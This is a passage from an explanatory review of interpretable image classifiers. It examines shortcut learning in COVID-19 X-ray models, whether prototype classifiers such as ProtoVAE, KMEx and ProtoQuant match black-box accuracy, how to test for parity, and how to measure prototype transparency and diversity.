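A test can also make a model look far more reliable than it is. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks had learned.

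The X-rays of people with COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, while those of people without it came from a collection of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of the lettering, therefore perfectly predicted the diagnosis. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease, is called a shortcut.

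The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. Performance also didn't improve when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in the X-ray, so the drop wasn't because the Spanish cases were harder to see.

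Relevance maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the image or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Since such maps can mislead, DeGrave and colleagues also tested the letters directly by swapping them between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that changes this large were very unlikely to be due to chance.

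A test at another hospital showed that the networks were unreliable, so a defender of the reliability view can say that this was the only problem. That reply is partly right, but some shortcuts work at other hospitals too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays at hospitals they had not trained on. If more men than women have the disease at both the original hospital and the new one, a network could use sex to predict the disease and pass the tests at both.

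Even a clue that works everywhere can mislead a doctor who doesn't know the program is using it. DeGrave, quoted by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), points out that a doctor expects an X-ray finding to reflect signs of disease in the image, and might make an inappropriate diagnosis if the finding was based only on the patient's old age. The doctor could then count the patient's age twice. For example, if age leads the doctor to estimate a 25% chance of disease, the odds are 1 to 3. If the program then reports a finding that normally doubles the odds, the doctor arrives at 2 to 3, or 40%. But if the finding was based only on age, the chance is still 25%.

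The Allen School article says that at least one of the faulty models was deployed in several hospitals, possibly just for research, and DeGrave thought that clinical use was rare or nonexistent. Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. More data of the same kind may not help, however. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that the problem is not confined to COVID-19 or to particular network designs.

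The networks in this study were black boxes, but the result also raises a problem for accuracy parity. A self-explaining classifier trained on the same X-rays could have matched a network's high score by relying on the letters. One that looked only at the lungs would probably have scored lower on X-rays from the same collections, and so failed the accuracy condition even though its reasons were better. The value of parity as evidence therefore depends on both the test and the black box used for comparison.

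### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even a good test may not single out one explanation. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same events differently. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and many of these sets will usually predict an outcome with errors within 1% of the lowest. Each set suggests a different account of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

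Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, showed that prototype classifiers have the same property. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given type whose loss, the quantity minimized in training, stays below some limit. Finding every such ProtoPNet is not feasible, so Donnelly and colleagues kept the encoder and prototypes of one trained network, varied only the weights in its last layer, and let each prototype count only toward its own class.

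Close to the best weights, the loss rises roughly like the sides of a bowl. The acceptable weights w are therefore approximately those that satisfy

½(w − w\*)ᵀH(w − w\*) ≤ θ − ℓ(w\*)

where w\* is the best set of weights, ℓ(w\*) is its loss, θ is the highest acceptable loss, and H is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. With a single weight, H is just a number. If the permitted increase in loss is 0.01 and H is 2, the weight can move by at most 0.1 either way. If H is 0.02, it can move by 1. A flat direction thus leaves a lot of room for models that weigh their prototypes differently but perform about equally well.

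Donnelly and colleagues tested their method on three image datasets with six encoders. They removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes one at a time, picking a new model from the set after each removal. Test accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. In one case, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. A user would have seen a different reason for the same prediction, and could not have detected the change from accuracy, which stayed the same.

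In another experiment, they put colored squares on the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different color for each species, so the network could learn to recognize squares instead of birds. They then asked 31 people to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The participants removed about 81 prototypes on average, and accuracy on held-out photographs fell by only 0.5 percentage points. The original network and the corrected ones were almost equally accurate, even though the original relied on dozens of prototypes that had nothing to do with birds.

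A classifier for skin lesions gave a more mixed result. Donnelly and colleagues removed nine of its 21 prototypes because they duplicated others or did not focus on the lesion, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The method indicated that removing a tenth suspicious prototype would take the model out of the Rashomon set. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The classifier may have depended on a shortcut, or the picture of the prototype may have given a poor idea of what it responded to, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

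These experiments probably understate the variety, since all the models from one network share its encoder and prototypes. But different explanations can all be faithful. If two equally accurate classifiers give different reasons for calling a bird a sparrow, each explanation may correctly describe its own classifier's calculation. Accuracy and faithfulness together therefore don't settle which classifier gives the better account of what distinguishes sparrows. The variety can still help someone who wants a classifier with acceptable reasoning, because there are many to choose from.

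### What a user can infer

The four possible combinations of accuracy and faithfulness justify different conclusions.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifier | Rely on predictions for cases like those in the test. Treat the explanation as a true account of the classifier and as a hypothesis about the world. | Rely on predictions for cases like those in the test. Conclude nothing from the explanation. |
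| Inaccurate classifier | Do not rely on predictions in general. Use the explanation to find faults, or to find the cases in which the classifier does well. | Conclude nothing from either. |

An accurate classifier with unfaithful explanations is probably the most dangerous of these. If a COVID-19 classifier relies on the lettering but its explanations point to the lungs, a doctor would see good test results and sensible reasons, and might confidently use it at a hospital with different lettering. Faithful explanations would point to the lettering, and the doctor would know to be careful. An inaccurate classifier with unfaithful explanations is less dangerous because an ordinary accuracy test is enough to reject it.

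An inaccurate classifier can still be useful if its explanations are faithful. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time on a two-class problem, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose it assesses equal numbers of salaried and self-employed loan applicants, and is right for 80% of the salaried and 20% of the self-employed. If an explanation reveals this pattern, a loan officer can rely on the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the others. The officer then has warranted trust in some of the model's predictions, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. For Jacovi and colleagues, trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones, and average accuracy doesn't show which are which.

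Users rarely know both whether a classifier is accurate and whether its explanations are faithful. A test score helps them judge its accuracy, but it is weak evidence about the faithfulness of its explanations.

### Accuracy beyond the average

Average accuracy can also hide failures. Suppose a classifier is right for 98% of patients in one group and 68% in another that makes up a tenth of the total. Its overall accuracy is 95%. A black box that is right for 95% of both groups has the same average, so the classifier achieves parity, even though it makes more than six times as many mistakes as the black box in the smaller group. Murdoch and colleagues therefore want to know not only the average but also how errors are distributed, and whether the model changes dramatically after training on slightly less data.

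Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, develop this idea into a framework called TRUST. Yu was also an author of the 2019 paper. The framework grades methods of interpretation in five tiers, with later tiers requiring stronger independent evidence:

1. The model predicts well, the explanation describes it faithfully, and the information is useful to a particular audience. Developers must report several measures of accuracy, such as worst-case error, and break them down by important subgroups.
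2. Independent experts can check the explanations efficiently. The reviews should guard against persuasive nonsense, for example by mixing in fake findings without telling the reviewers which they are.
3. Explanations stay stable when inputs change slightly, and they mean the same thing to people from different fields.
4. The method works on dozens of varied datasets, including some for which researchers already know the right answer.
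5. The explanations lead to new experiments or interventions, and these confirm them.

Accuracy is therefore only part of the lowest tier, which requires a stricter kind of accuracy than the 2022 definition does. The higher tiers also address problems that no accuracy score can solve. For instance, if two equally accurate models give different accounts of a disease, a new experiment may show which account is right.

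Sanchez and Yu illustrate the framework with iterative random forests, a method for finding combinations of genes or proteins that act together. In a study of how human cells process RNA, the method scored 0.51 on a measure of predictive performance, compared with 0.44 for ordinary random forests. In a study of a heart disease, biologists reviewed the method's top results mixed with middling and random combinations as controls, without knowing which were which. These are much harder tests than a comparison of average accuracy. But Yu helped develop the method, and the framework's principles came partly from that work, so the method's good results are not independent evidence that the tiers are right.

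## Do self-explaining classifiers predict as well as black boxes?

A self-explaining classifier can meet the accuracy condition only if an explanation can be built in without reducing accuracy. Researchers disagree about how often building one in reduces accuracy, partly because the answer depends on the data. On tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of previous arrests, simple models often predict as well as complicated ones. On images, self-explaining classifiers have ranged from slightly more accurate than their black-box counterparts to 28 percentage points less accurate.

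### The dispute over accuracy and interpretability

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. The learning algorithm CORELS produced a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors. On records from Broward County, Florida, the rule list and COMPAS had similar error rates.

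Rudin also criticizes the evidence on the other side. A well-known chart from DARPA, the US defense research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, but its axes have no units and it isn't based on data. She doubts that anyone could produce such a curve fairly, since it might mean comparing a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep network. She also thinks it is a mistake to hold the dataset fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but the team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

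She makes a more cautious claim about images, that designers can build in "some forms of interpretability" without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which she co-wrote, also makes an exception for sparsity, meaning very small models, because shrinking a model almost always lowers its accuracy. That exception matters here because people find short explanations easier to read.

Interpretable models can also take more work. Rudin accepts this and thinks the effort worthwhile for high-stakes decisions. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls this a trade-off between interpretability and efficiency, because experts have to build their knowledge of the subject into the model. It also quotes three particle physicists who expected neural networks to involve a trade-off between interpretability and performance.

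Direct comparisons have had mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research, where combinations of many models beat single decision trees and rule lists only slightly. Another study it reviews, on public policy, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917, and an interpretable model that sums a separate curve for each feature had an AUC of 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

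These studies mostly cover small models, but a prototype classifier is a deep network with a readable last stage. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) still describes building truly interpretable models with black-box accuracy as an unsolved problem. The relevant test compares the accuracy of a prototype classifier and a black box that use the same encoder.

### The 2022 comparison

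Gautam and colleagues ran this test for ProtoVAE on five image datasets. They used small encoders, with between three and eight convolutional layers (layers that look for local patterns), and trained each model four times. They also gave ProtoVAE's encoder to three earlier self-explaining designs. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Black box | ProtoVAE | FLINT | SENN | ProtoPNet |
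|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 94.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.5 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 88.3 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 83.9 | 84.6 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 67.8 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.7 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 79.3 | 58.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.3 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 88.6 |

ProtoVAE beat the black box on every dataset except SVHN, where it was 0.1 points behind, although Gautam and colleagues write that it won on all of them. The SVHN gap is well within the variation between runs, and this is still a good result. They suggest that ProtoVAE's extra training terms helped by preventing the network from fitting its training data too closely.

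ProtoPNet did far worse, which the researchers attributed to the way it fixes each prototype to a piece of a training image. Its prototypes had also collapsed. For the class "lion" in QuickDraw, five of the ten prototypes were the same uninformative sketch, and the other five were all another sketch.

The models used the same encoder but different training schedules. On QuickDraw, for instance, the black box went through the training data four times, ProtoVAE ten times and ProtoPNet 51 times. Four passes may have been best for the black box, but the paper doesn't show this, and ProtoVAE's lead on QuickDraw was only 0.8 points.

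### The 2024 comparison

In the KMEx paper, Gautam and colleagues compared ProtoVAE, ProtoPNet and FLINT again, this time mostly with a larger encoder called ResNet34. It had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They added two datasets: STL-10, which has larger photographs but only 5,000 of them for training, and CelebA, in which the task was to classify celebrities as male or female. These are averages over five runs:

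| Dataset | Black box | KMEx | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE | FLINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4* | 99.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.7* | 91.8 |
| SVHN | 92.6 | 92.4 | 94.4 | 93.8* | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 83.0* | 82.2 |
| STL-10 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 85.6 | 87.5 |
| QuickDraw | 86.5 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| CelebA | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 97.2 |

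\* ProtoVAE with its original small encoder.

ProtoPNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 67.8% to 84.9%, and on QuickDraw it went from worst to best. The new version had a larger, pretrained encoder, five prototypes per class instead of ten, and a different training schedule. Its prototypes also now stood for whole images, because Gautam and colleagues averaged the grid of cells into a single list of numbers before comparing it with the prototypes. Nobody tested these changes separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the new version still fixed its prototypes to training data, so that practice can't by itself explain the poor results of 2022.

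ProtoVAE had failed to converge on some datasets with the larger encoder, so Gautam and colleagues kept its old encoder on four of the seven, including CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result, where ProtoVAE appears to have lost its lead with 83.0% against 85.6%, is therefore not a fair comparison. In the three fair comparisons, ProtoVAE was 6.2 points behind on STL-10, 1.4 points behind on QuickDraw and 0.1 points ahead on CelebA. The STL-10 gap means about 500 more mistakes on its 8,000 test images.

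There was already a hint of this in the 2022 paper's supplement, where ProtoVAE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.6% to 80.5% with another pretrained encoder, ResNet-18. However, the supplement gives no black-box result for that encoder.

Whether a self-explaining classifier matches a black box in accuracy therefore depends on the model, the encoder and the dataset. ProtoVAE matched the black box on CIFAR-10 with a small encoder, but not on STL-10 with a large one. Training settings also matter. Two papers tested ProtoVAE on CIFAR-10 with the same encoder design, but with different numbers of prototypes, training lengths and random alterations to the training images. It scored 84.6% in one and 83.0% in the other, a difference more than twice its original lead over the black box.

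### KMEx: keeping the black box's encoder

KMEx stayed within 0.3 points of its black box on all seven datasets. It converts a trained network in three steps:

1. Keep the encoder exactly as it is and discard the final classifier.
2. Compute the embeddings of all the training images in one class, and run k-means on them to find a few prototypes. K-means starts with some provisional centers, assigns each embedding to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until little changes. Do this for every class.
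3. Give each new image the class of the nearest prototype.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with a sparrow prototype at (4, 1) and a wren prototype at (1, 3). A new image has the embedding (3, 2). Its squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2 from the sparrow prototype and 4 + 1 = 5 from the wren prototype, so KMEx labels it a sparrow. The explanation is the training image closest to the sparrow prototype.

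The small loss of accuracy is not surprising. The black box's own classifier was linear, which means that it separated classes with flat boundaries, and training had already pushed the encoder to arrange the embeddings so that flat boundaries would work. The boundary between two prototypes is flat too. An embedding z is closer to prototype a than to prototype b exactly when

2z · (a − b) > ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

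and this is a linear rule. In the example, the left side is 2 × (3 × 3 + 2 × (−2)) = 10 and the right side is 17 − 10 = 7, so the sparrow wins again. With several prototypes per class, the boundary consists of several flat pieces.

The new boundary may differ from the old one, so KMEx works only if the encoder has separated the classes well and the prototypes are well placed. When Gautam and colleagues replaced standard k-means with a version that repeatedly splits the data in two, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.6% to 26.4% on QuickDraw.

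Accuracy also depends on the kind of explanation. On photographs of 200 bird species, KMEx with whole-image prototypes scored 78.4%, almost the same as the black box's 78.6%. But a user may want to know which part of the bird mattered, and a version that classified each of 49 image patches separately and took a majority vote scored only 70.0%.

KMEx weakens the objection that interpretability takes too much work. Full training on CIFAR-10 took about ten minutes, compared with more than an hour and a half for ProtoPNet or ProtoVAE. But the 0.3-point limit comes from seven image datasets and doesn't hold everywhere. Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues applied KMEx to a black box that detects anomalies in time series. On water-flow records, the resulting model scored 0.6 to 1.6 points below the black box at separating abnormal series from normal ones. This may be because anomaly detection depends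 on the classifier's exact probabilities as well as its top choice, and KMEx can change the probabilities while keeping most of the top choices the same.

### ImageNet and the length of explanations

Most of the datasets in these comparisons have only ten classes. The standard ImageNet test has 1,000, and many prototype models have struggled with it. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, came fairly close to parity by also leaving a trained encoder unchanged. Their method learns a "codebook" of prototypes that all the classes share, measures how strongly each prototype appears anywhere in the image, and adds up these scores with weights that cannot be negative. They compared it with InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method that also keeps the encoder frozen:

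| Encoder | Black box | ProtoQuant | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85 | 77.86 | 67.80 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14 | 82.87 | 82.80 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70 | 80.13 | 79.20 |

InfoDisent's deficit was 13 points with a ResNet-50 encoder and about 1.5 points with each of the other encoders. ProtoQuant did better, but with ResNet-50 it was still about 3 points less accurate than its black-box counterpart. On smaller datasets of birds, dogs, cars and flowers, its accuracy ranged from 2 points below its counterpart's to 2.6 points above. *Tell me why* (2025) also reports competitive accuracy for ProtoFM, which turns large general-purpose vision models into self-explaining classifiers.

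ProtoQuant's best scores depend on long explanations, however. With its full codebook and a ConvNeXt-Tiny encoder, it classified 87.76% of the bird photographs correctly. When Janusz and colleagues limited each species to its ten most heavily weighted prototypes, accuracy fell to 67.21%. Further training raised this to 86.07%, still below the black box's 88.4%. This is the trade-off with sparsity that Rudin and her co-authors acknowledged. If users will see ten prototypes, the ten-prototype version should have to match the black box.

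### Medicine and security

The evidence from medicine is encouraging but hard to generalize. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, notes that several have matched black boxes on their own benchmarks, though with more complicated designs and training. Nearly all of the evidence concerns classification. Of the survey's 22 classification studies, 17 offered explanations based on image parts or similar cases. None of its 27 studies of segmentation (outlining something such as a tumor) did so. Whether such explanations would reduce segmentation accuracy is an open question.

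Computer security is a different kind of test because the data are tables of features, and neighboring columns may be unrelated. XSEC, the classifier in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, therefore learns a mask for each prototype, which selects a few features, such as the number of links in a PDF. An encoder turns the selected features into an embedding, and from there XSEC works much like ProtoPNet.

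Across five tasks, XSEC averaged 97.3% accuracy and an ordinary neural network averaged 98.2%. XSEC's average error rate was therefore about 1.5 times as high, though the paper describes the loss of performance as minimal. On a test set of about 2,000 files for detecting malicious PDFs, XSEC made 21 mistakes (98.95% accuracy) and the ordinary network made 3 (99.85%). XSEC raised 7 false alarms and missed 14 malicious files, while the ordinary network raised 1 and missed 2.

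In the same experiments, another self-explaining classifier, a version of ProtoPNet adapted to tables, beat XSEC on all five tasks and averaged 98.4%, the same as the best black box. XSEC's loss of accuracy was therefore not simply a result of its self-explaining design. XSEC improved with more prototypes. On the PDFs, it did no better than chance with three per class but reached 99.80% with 30. On several of the datasets, though, its explanations did worse on tests of faithfulness once it had more than ten prototypes per class, so the most accurate version did not have the best explanations.

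### How to test for parity

For a fair test, *Deep Prototype Learning* recommends comparing interpretable and ordinary variants with the same encoder and training labels. This isolates the effect of the explanation machinery, provided that researchers put equal effort into tuning both models.

Small differences in the baseline can still change the accuracy gap. The black-box ViT-B/16 in the ImageNet comparison scored 80.70% with a final stage that averages information from the whole image, and 81.07% with its usual final stage. ProtoQuant scored 0.57 points lower than the first version and 0.94 points lower than the second. The first version is more similar to ProtoQuant, but a user choosing a model would probably want to know about the second.

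A black-box counterpart can also be too weak to be a useful baseline. Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues' model, ProtoX-AD, beat its counterpart on the water-flow records, but isolation forest, a simple method that works directly on the measurements, also beat that black box in every setting. Matching the black box was therefore not much of an achievement on those data, and also comparing the model with the best available method would make this obvious.

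Accuracy also varies with the random starting point of training, so researchers train each model several times and often check whether the difference between models is statistically significant. The ProtoVAE paper puts the best result in bold, along with any result that is not significantly different from it. But models with no significant difference between them may still differ in accuracy, because the experiment may have been too small or too noisy to detect it.

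An equivalence test avoids this mistake. Researchers decide in advance on a margin, the largest loss of accuracy they would accept, and declare parity only if the data rule out a larger one. In practice, they can calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin. Here are three cases, treating the runs as independent:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Parity within half a point? |
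|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMEx and its black box on CIFAR-10, five runs | −0.3 | −0.4 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| ProtoVAE and its black box on SVHN, four runs | −0.1 | −0.5 to +0.3 | No | Borderline |
| An invented classifier whose accuracy varies by about two points between runs, four runs | −2.0 | −4.7 to +0.7 | No | No |

KMEx is measurably worse than its black box, but the difference is too small to matter for most purposes. The invented classifier might be more than four points worse, but it would still pass if the only test were for a significant difference.

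Repeated training does not account for luck in the choice of test images. To address this, *PiPViT* (2025), a study of retinal scans, resampled its test set 1,000 times and recalculated the scores. A thorough test would both repeat the training and resample the test set. The XSEC paper doesn't report how accuracy varies between runs, so a different training run might have produced a better XSEC. But its result on PDFs is unlikely to be luck in the choice of files. Even if XSEC and the ordinary network had no mistakes in common, they would have disagreed about 24 files, and two equally good models would split those at least as unevenly as 21 to 3 less than once in 3,000 tries.

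Statistics can't determine the acceptable margin in accuracy, because it depends on the consequences of the mistakes. Rudin has suggested that the law might forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model has "the same level of performance". A regulator would then have to decide whether a deficit of 0.3 points counts as the same. Her milder proposal would only require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would leave that judgment to the buyer.

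A single margin for overall accuracy is also too crude. A company might accept a few more false alarms about PDFs but no more missed malware, so it would need a separate margin for each. Different groups of people may also need their own margins. Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoVAE on CelebA and found one of its male prototypes among the embeddings of women. They guessed that it helped the model recognize men with long hair, whom no other male prototype represented. CelebA labels each photograph with 40 attributes, so researchers could compare the error rates of the classifier and its black-box counterpart for many such groups.

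Finally, two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. KMEx misclassified 14.7% of the CIFAR-10 images, and its black box misclassified 14.4%. If none of the mistakes overlapped, the two models would disagree on about 29% of the images. The real figure is probably far lower because they share an encoder, but a hospital replacing its black box with a KMEx version would want to know which patients' diagnoses would change.

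## How are transparency and diversity measured, and what do they add?

Only the broad definition of trustworthiness includes transparency and diversity. Researchers long judged these properties mainly by looking at pictures of prototypes. Gautam and colleagues designed ProtoVAE to have both, but later quantitative tests revealed problems with each.

### How ProtoVAE pursues both

ProtoVAE is a variational autoencoder with a classifier attached. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to rebuild each image from its embedding. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a center μ and a spread σ for each image, and the model samples the embedding from the bell-shaped distribution they describe. Training therefore exposes the decoder to points around each center, and neighboring points come to produce similar images. As a result, the decoder can produce an image of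 a prototype even when the prototype matches no training image.

The model uses each embedding twice. The decoder rebuilds the image from it, and the classifier compares it with every prototype, using ProtoPNet's similarity formula and a linear layer. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

L = L_pred + L_orth + L_VAE

The prediction term, L_pred, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. It is 0.04 for a probability of 96% and 0.69 for a probability of 50%. This term also separates the prototypes of different classes, because the classes have to be separable by a linear layer.

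The orthonormality term is meant to separate the prototypes within each class:

L_orth = Σₖ ‖Φₖᵀ Φₖ − I‖²

The columns of Φₖ are the prototypes of class k, minus their average. Multiplying Φₖᵀ by Φₖ gives the dot product of every pair of columns, and I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty adds up the squared differences between the entries of ΦₖᵀΦₖ and I, so it favors columns of length 1 at right angles to one another.

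For a single image x, the third term is

L_VAE = ‖x − x̂‖² + Σⱼ wⱼ · D( N(μ, σ) ‖ N(φⱼ, I) )

where x̂ is the rebuilt image and the φⱼ are the prototypes of the image's own class. The first part rewards accurate rebuilding. In the second, N(φⱼ, I) is a bell-shaped cloud of standard width around prototype j, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If the image's own spread is also standard, D is half the squared distance between μ and φⱼ. The weight wⱼ is prototype j's share of the image's total similarity to its class's prototypes. This part thus pulls each image toward the prototypes of its class, and gives most weight to those it already resembles.

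Gautam and colleagues removed some of these terms to test their effects. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 58.8% without the pull toward the prototypes, and the pictures became unreliable. Without the orthonormality term, the prototypes of each class clustered at the class's center. Accuracy was still 99.2%, so an accuracy test would hardly have revealed this loss of diversity.

The decoder makes the prototypes visible, but not always informative. With three prototypes per class on CIFAR-10, it was hard to tell that the "automobile" pictures showed cars. Using more prototypes, or giving more weight to reconstruction, made the pictures sharper. Sharper pictures may come with lower accuracy. On the house numbers in SVHN, a version with ten times the usual reconstruction weight scored 91.2%, compared with 92.2% at the usual weight.

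### Ghosting: a test of transparency

In the KMEx paper, Gautam and colleagues proposed a test of transparency that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the pictures. A prototype is "ghosted" if it is never the most similar prototype to any training image. The ghosting score is the share of such prototypes:

ghosting = 1 − U / (K × L)

K is the number of classes, L is the number of prototypes per class, and U is the number of prototypes that are the best match for at least one training image. If a model has ten classes with five prototypes each, and 20 of the 50 are the best match for at least one image, its score is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6, where a lower score is better.

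| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE | KMEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| SVHN | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| STL-10 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| QuickDraw | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

On MNIST, about 30 of ProtoPNet's 50 prototypes were ghosts. This is misleading because readers of the global explanation will assume that every picture shows something the classifier uses. A ghost may lie in a part of the embedding space that contains no images. Its picture could then suggest that the model has learned a style of handwriting that has little effect on its decisions, and a developer could spend time correcting a prototype that hardly matters.

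ProtoVAE had almost no ghosts on four datasets and many on the other three. It used the larger ResNet34 encoder only on those three, so either the encoder or the images could be the cause. KMEx's lack of ghosts is unsurprising, since each of its prototypes sits at the center of a group of training images, and at least one of those images will almost certainly have that prototype as its best match.

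The score also suits KMEx better than the other models. KMEx classifies an image by its nearest prototype alone, so a ghost has no effect on how it classifies the training images. ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE add up weighted scores from all their prototypes. If a photograph scores 2.40 with one sparrow prototype and 2.30 with another, and the weights are equal, the second contributes nearly as much as the first, but it still counts as a ghost if it always comes second. Gautam and colleagues describe ghosts as prototypes that the model never uses for prediction, which is too strong for ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE.

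The score can also be too lenient, because a prototype counts as fully used even if it is the best match for only one image in 60,000. Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026) instead counted the images closest to each prototype in *ProtoGMVAE*. They trained ProtoVAE with 20 prototypes to tell odd digits from even ones, and found that nearly all the test images were closest to the same few prototypes.

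### Why prototypes collapse

Prototype collapse means that several prototypes converge on the same or nearly the same point in the embedding space. ProtoPNet's "lion" prototypes did this on QuickDraw.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute prototype collapse to a known effect called neural collapse. Late in training, a network can keep reducing its prediction loss by making the embeddings of a class more alike, until they shrink toward the class average. If they reach a single point, all the prototypes of the class end up there too. Jia and colleagues argue that a penalty like ProtoVAE's cannot guarantee diversity, because the prediction loss may outweigh it. Their own model, AMP, makes prototype collapse impossible by allowing only prototypes that are exactly at right angles to each other.

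Two prototypes can be at right angles in the embedding space without giving different reasons. In the basic form of AMP, a class's score at one place in the image is the sum of the squared lengths of the embedding along each prototype's direction. If the embedding is (3, 4) and the prototypes lie along the two axes, their contributions are 9 and 16. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes the contributions to 24.5 and 0.5. The total is still 25, but the first explanation has two substantial reasons and the second has one. Jia and colleagues therefore also give the directions unequal weights and add penalties that favor compact, non-overlapping regions of the image.

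*Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) studies models that learn from unlabeled images and traces collapse to training the encoder and the prototypes together under one loss. In DINOv2, the collapse rate was 98% in the part that deals with whole images and 15.9% in the part that deals with small regions. The paper proposes training the prototypes with a separate objective. KMEx also separates the two steps.

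### The entropy score for diversity

To measure diversity, Gautam and colleagues used each model's own similarity function. For every prototype, they calculated its similarity to all the prototypes, including itself, and used softmax to turn the results into shares q. They then calculated the entropy of the shares, which is low when one share dominates and high when all are equal:

score = average over prototypes of ( −Σ q log q ) / log n

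Dividing by log n, where n is the total number of prototypes, keeps the score between 0 and 1. A lower score means the prototypes are more diverse. The score should be near 0 if every prototype resembles only itself, and it is 1 if all the prototypes are identical.

Suppose there are three prototypes, and the first has a similarity of 5 to itself and 0 to the others. Softmax turns (5, 0, 0) into shares of about 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007, and the score is about 0.07. Dividing the similarities by five gives (1, 0, 0), with shares of about 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212 and a score of about 0.89. The prototype resembles only itself in both cases, but rescaling alone moves the score from nearly the best value to nearly the worst.

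Comparisons between models with different similarity functions are therefore unreliable. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a model whose 50 prototypes are all at right angles would score about 0.995 and look almost completely collapsed. ProtoPNet's formula reaches 9.21 for a perfect match if ε is 0.0001, so a model with 50 prototypes can't score below about 0.013. KMEx uses the negative of the distance, which has no lower limit, so its score can be as close to zero as the distances allow.

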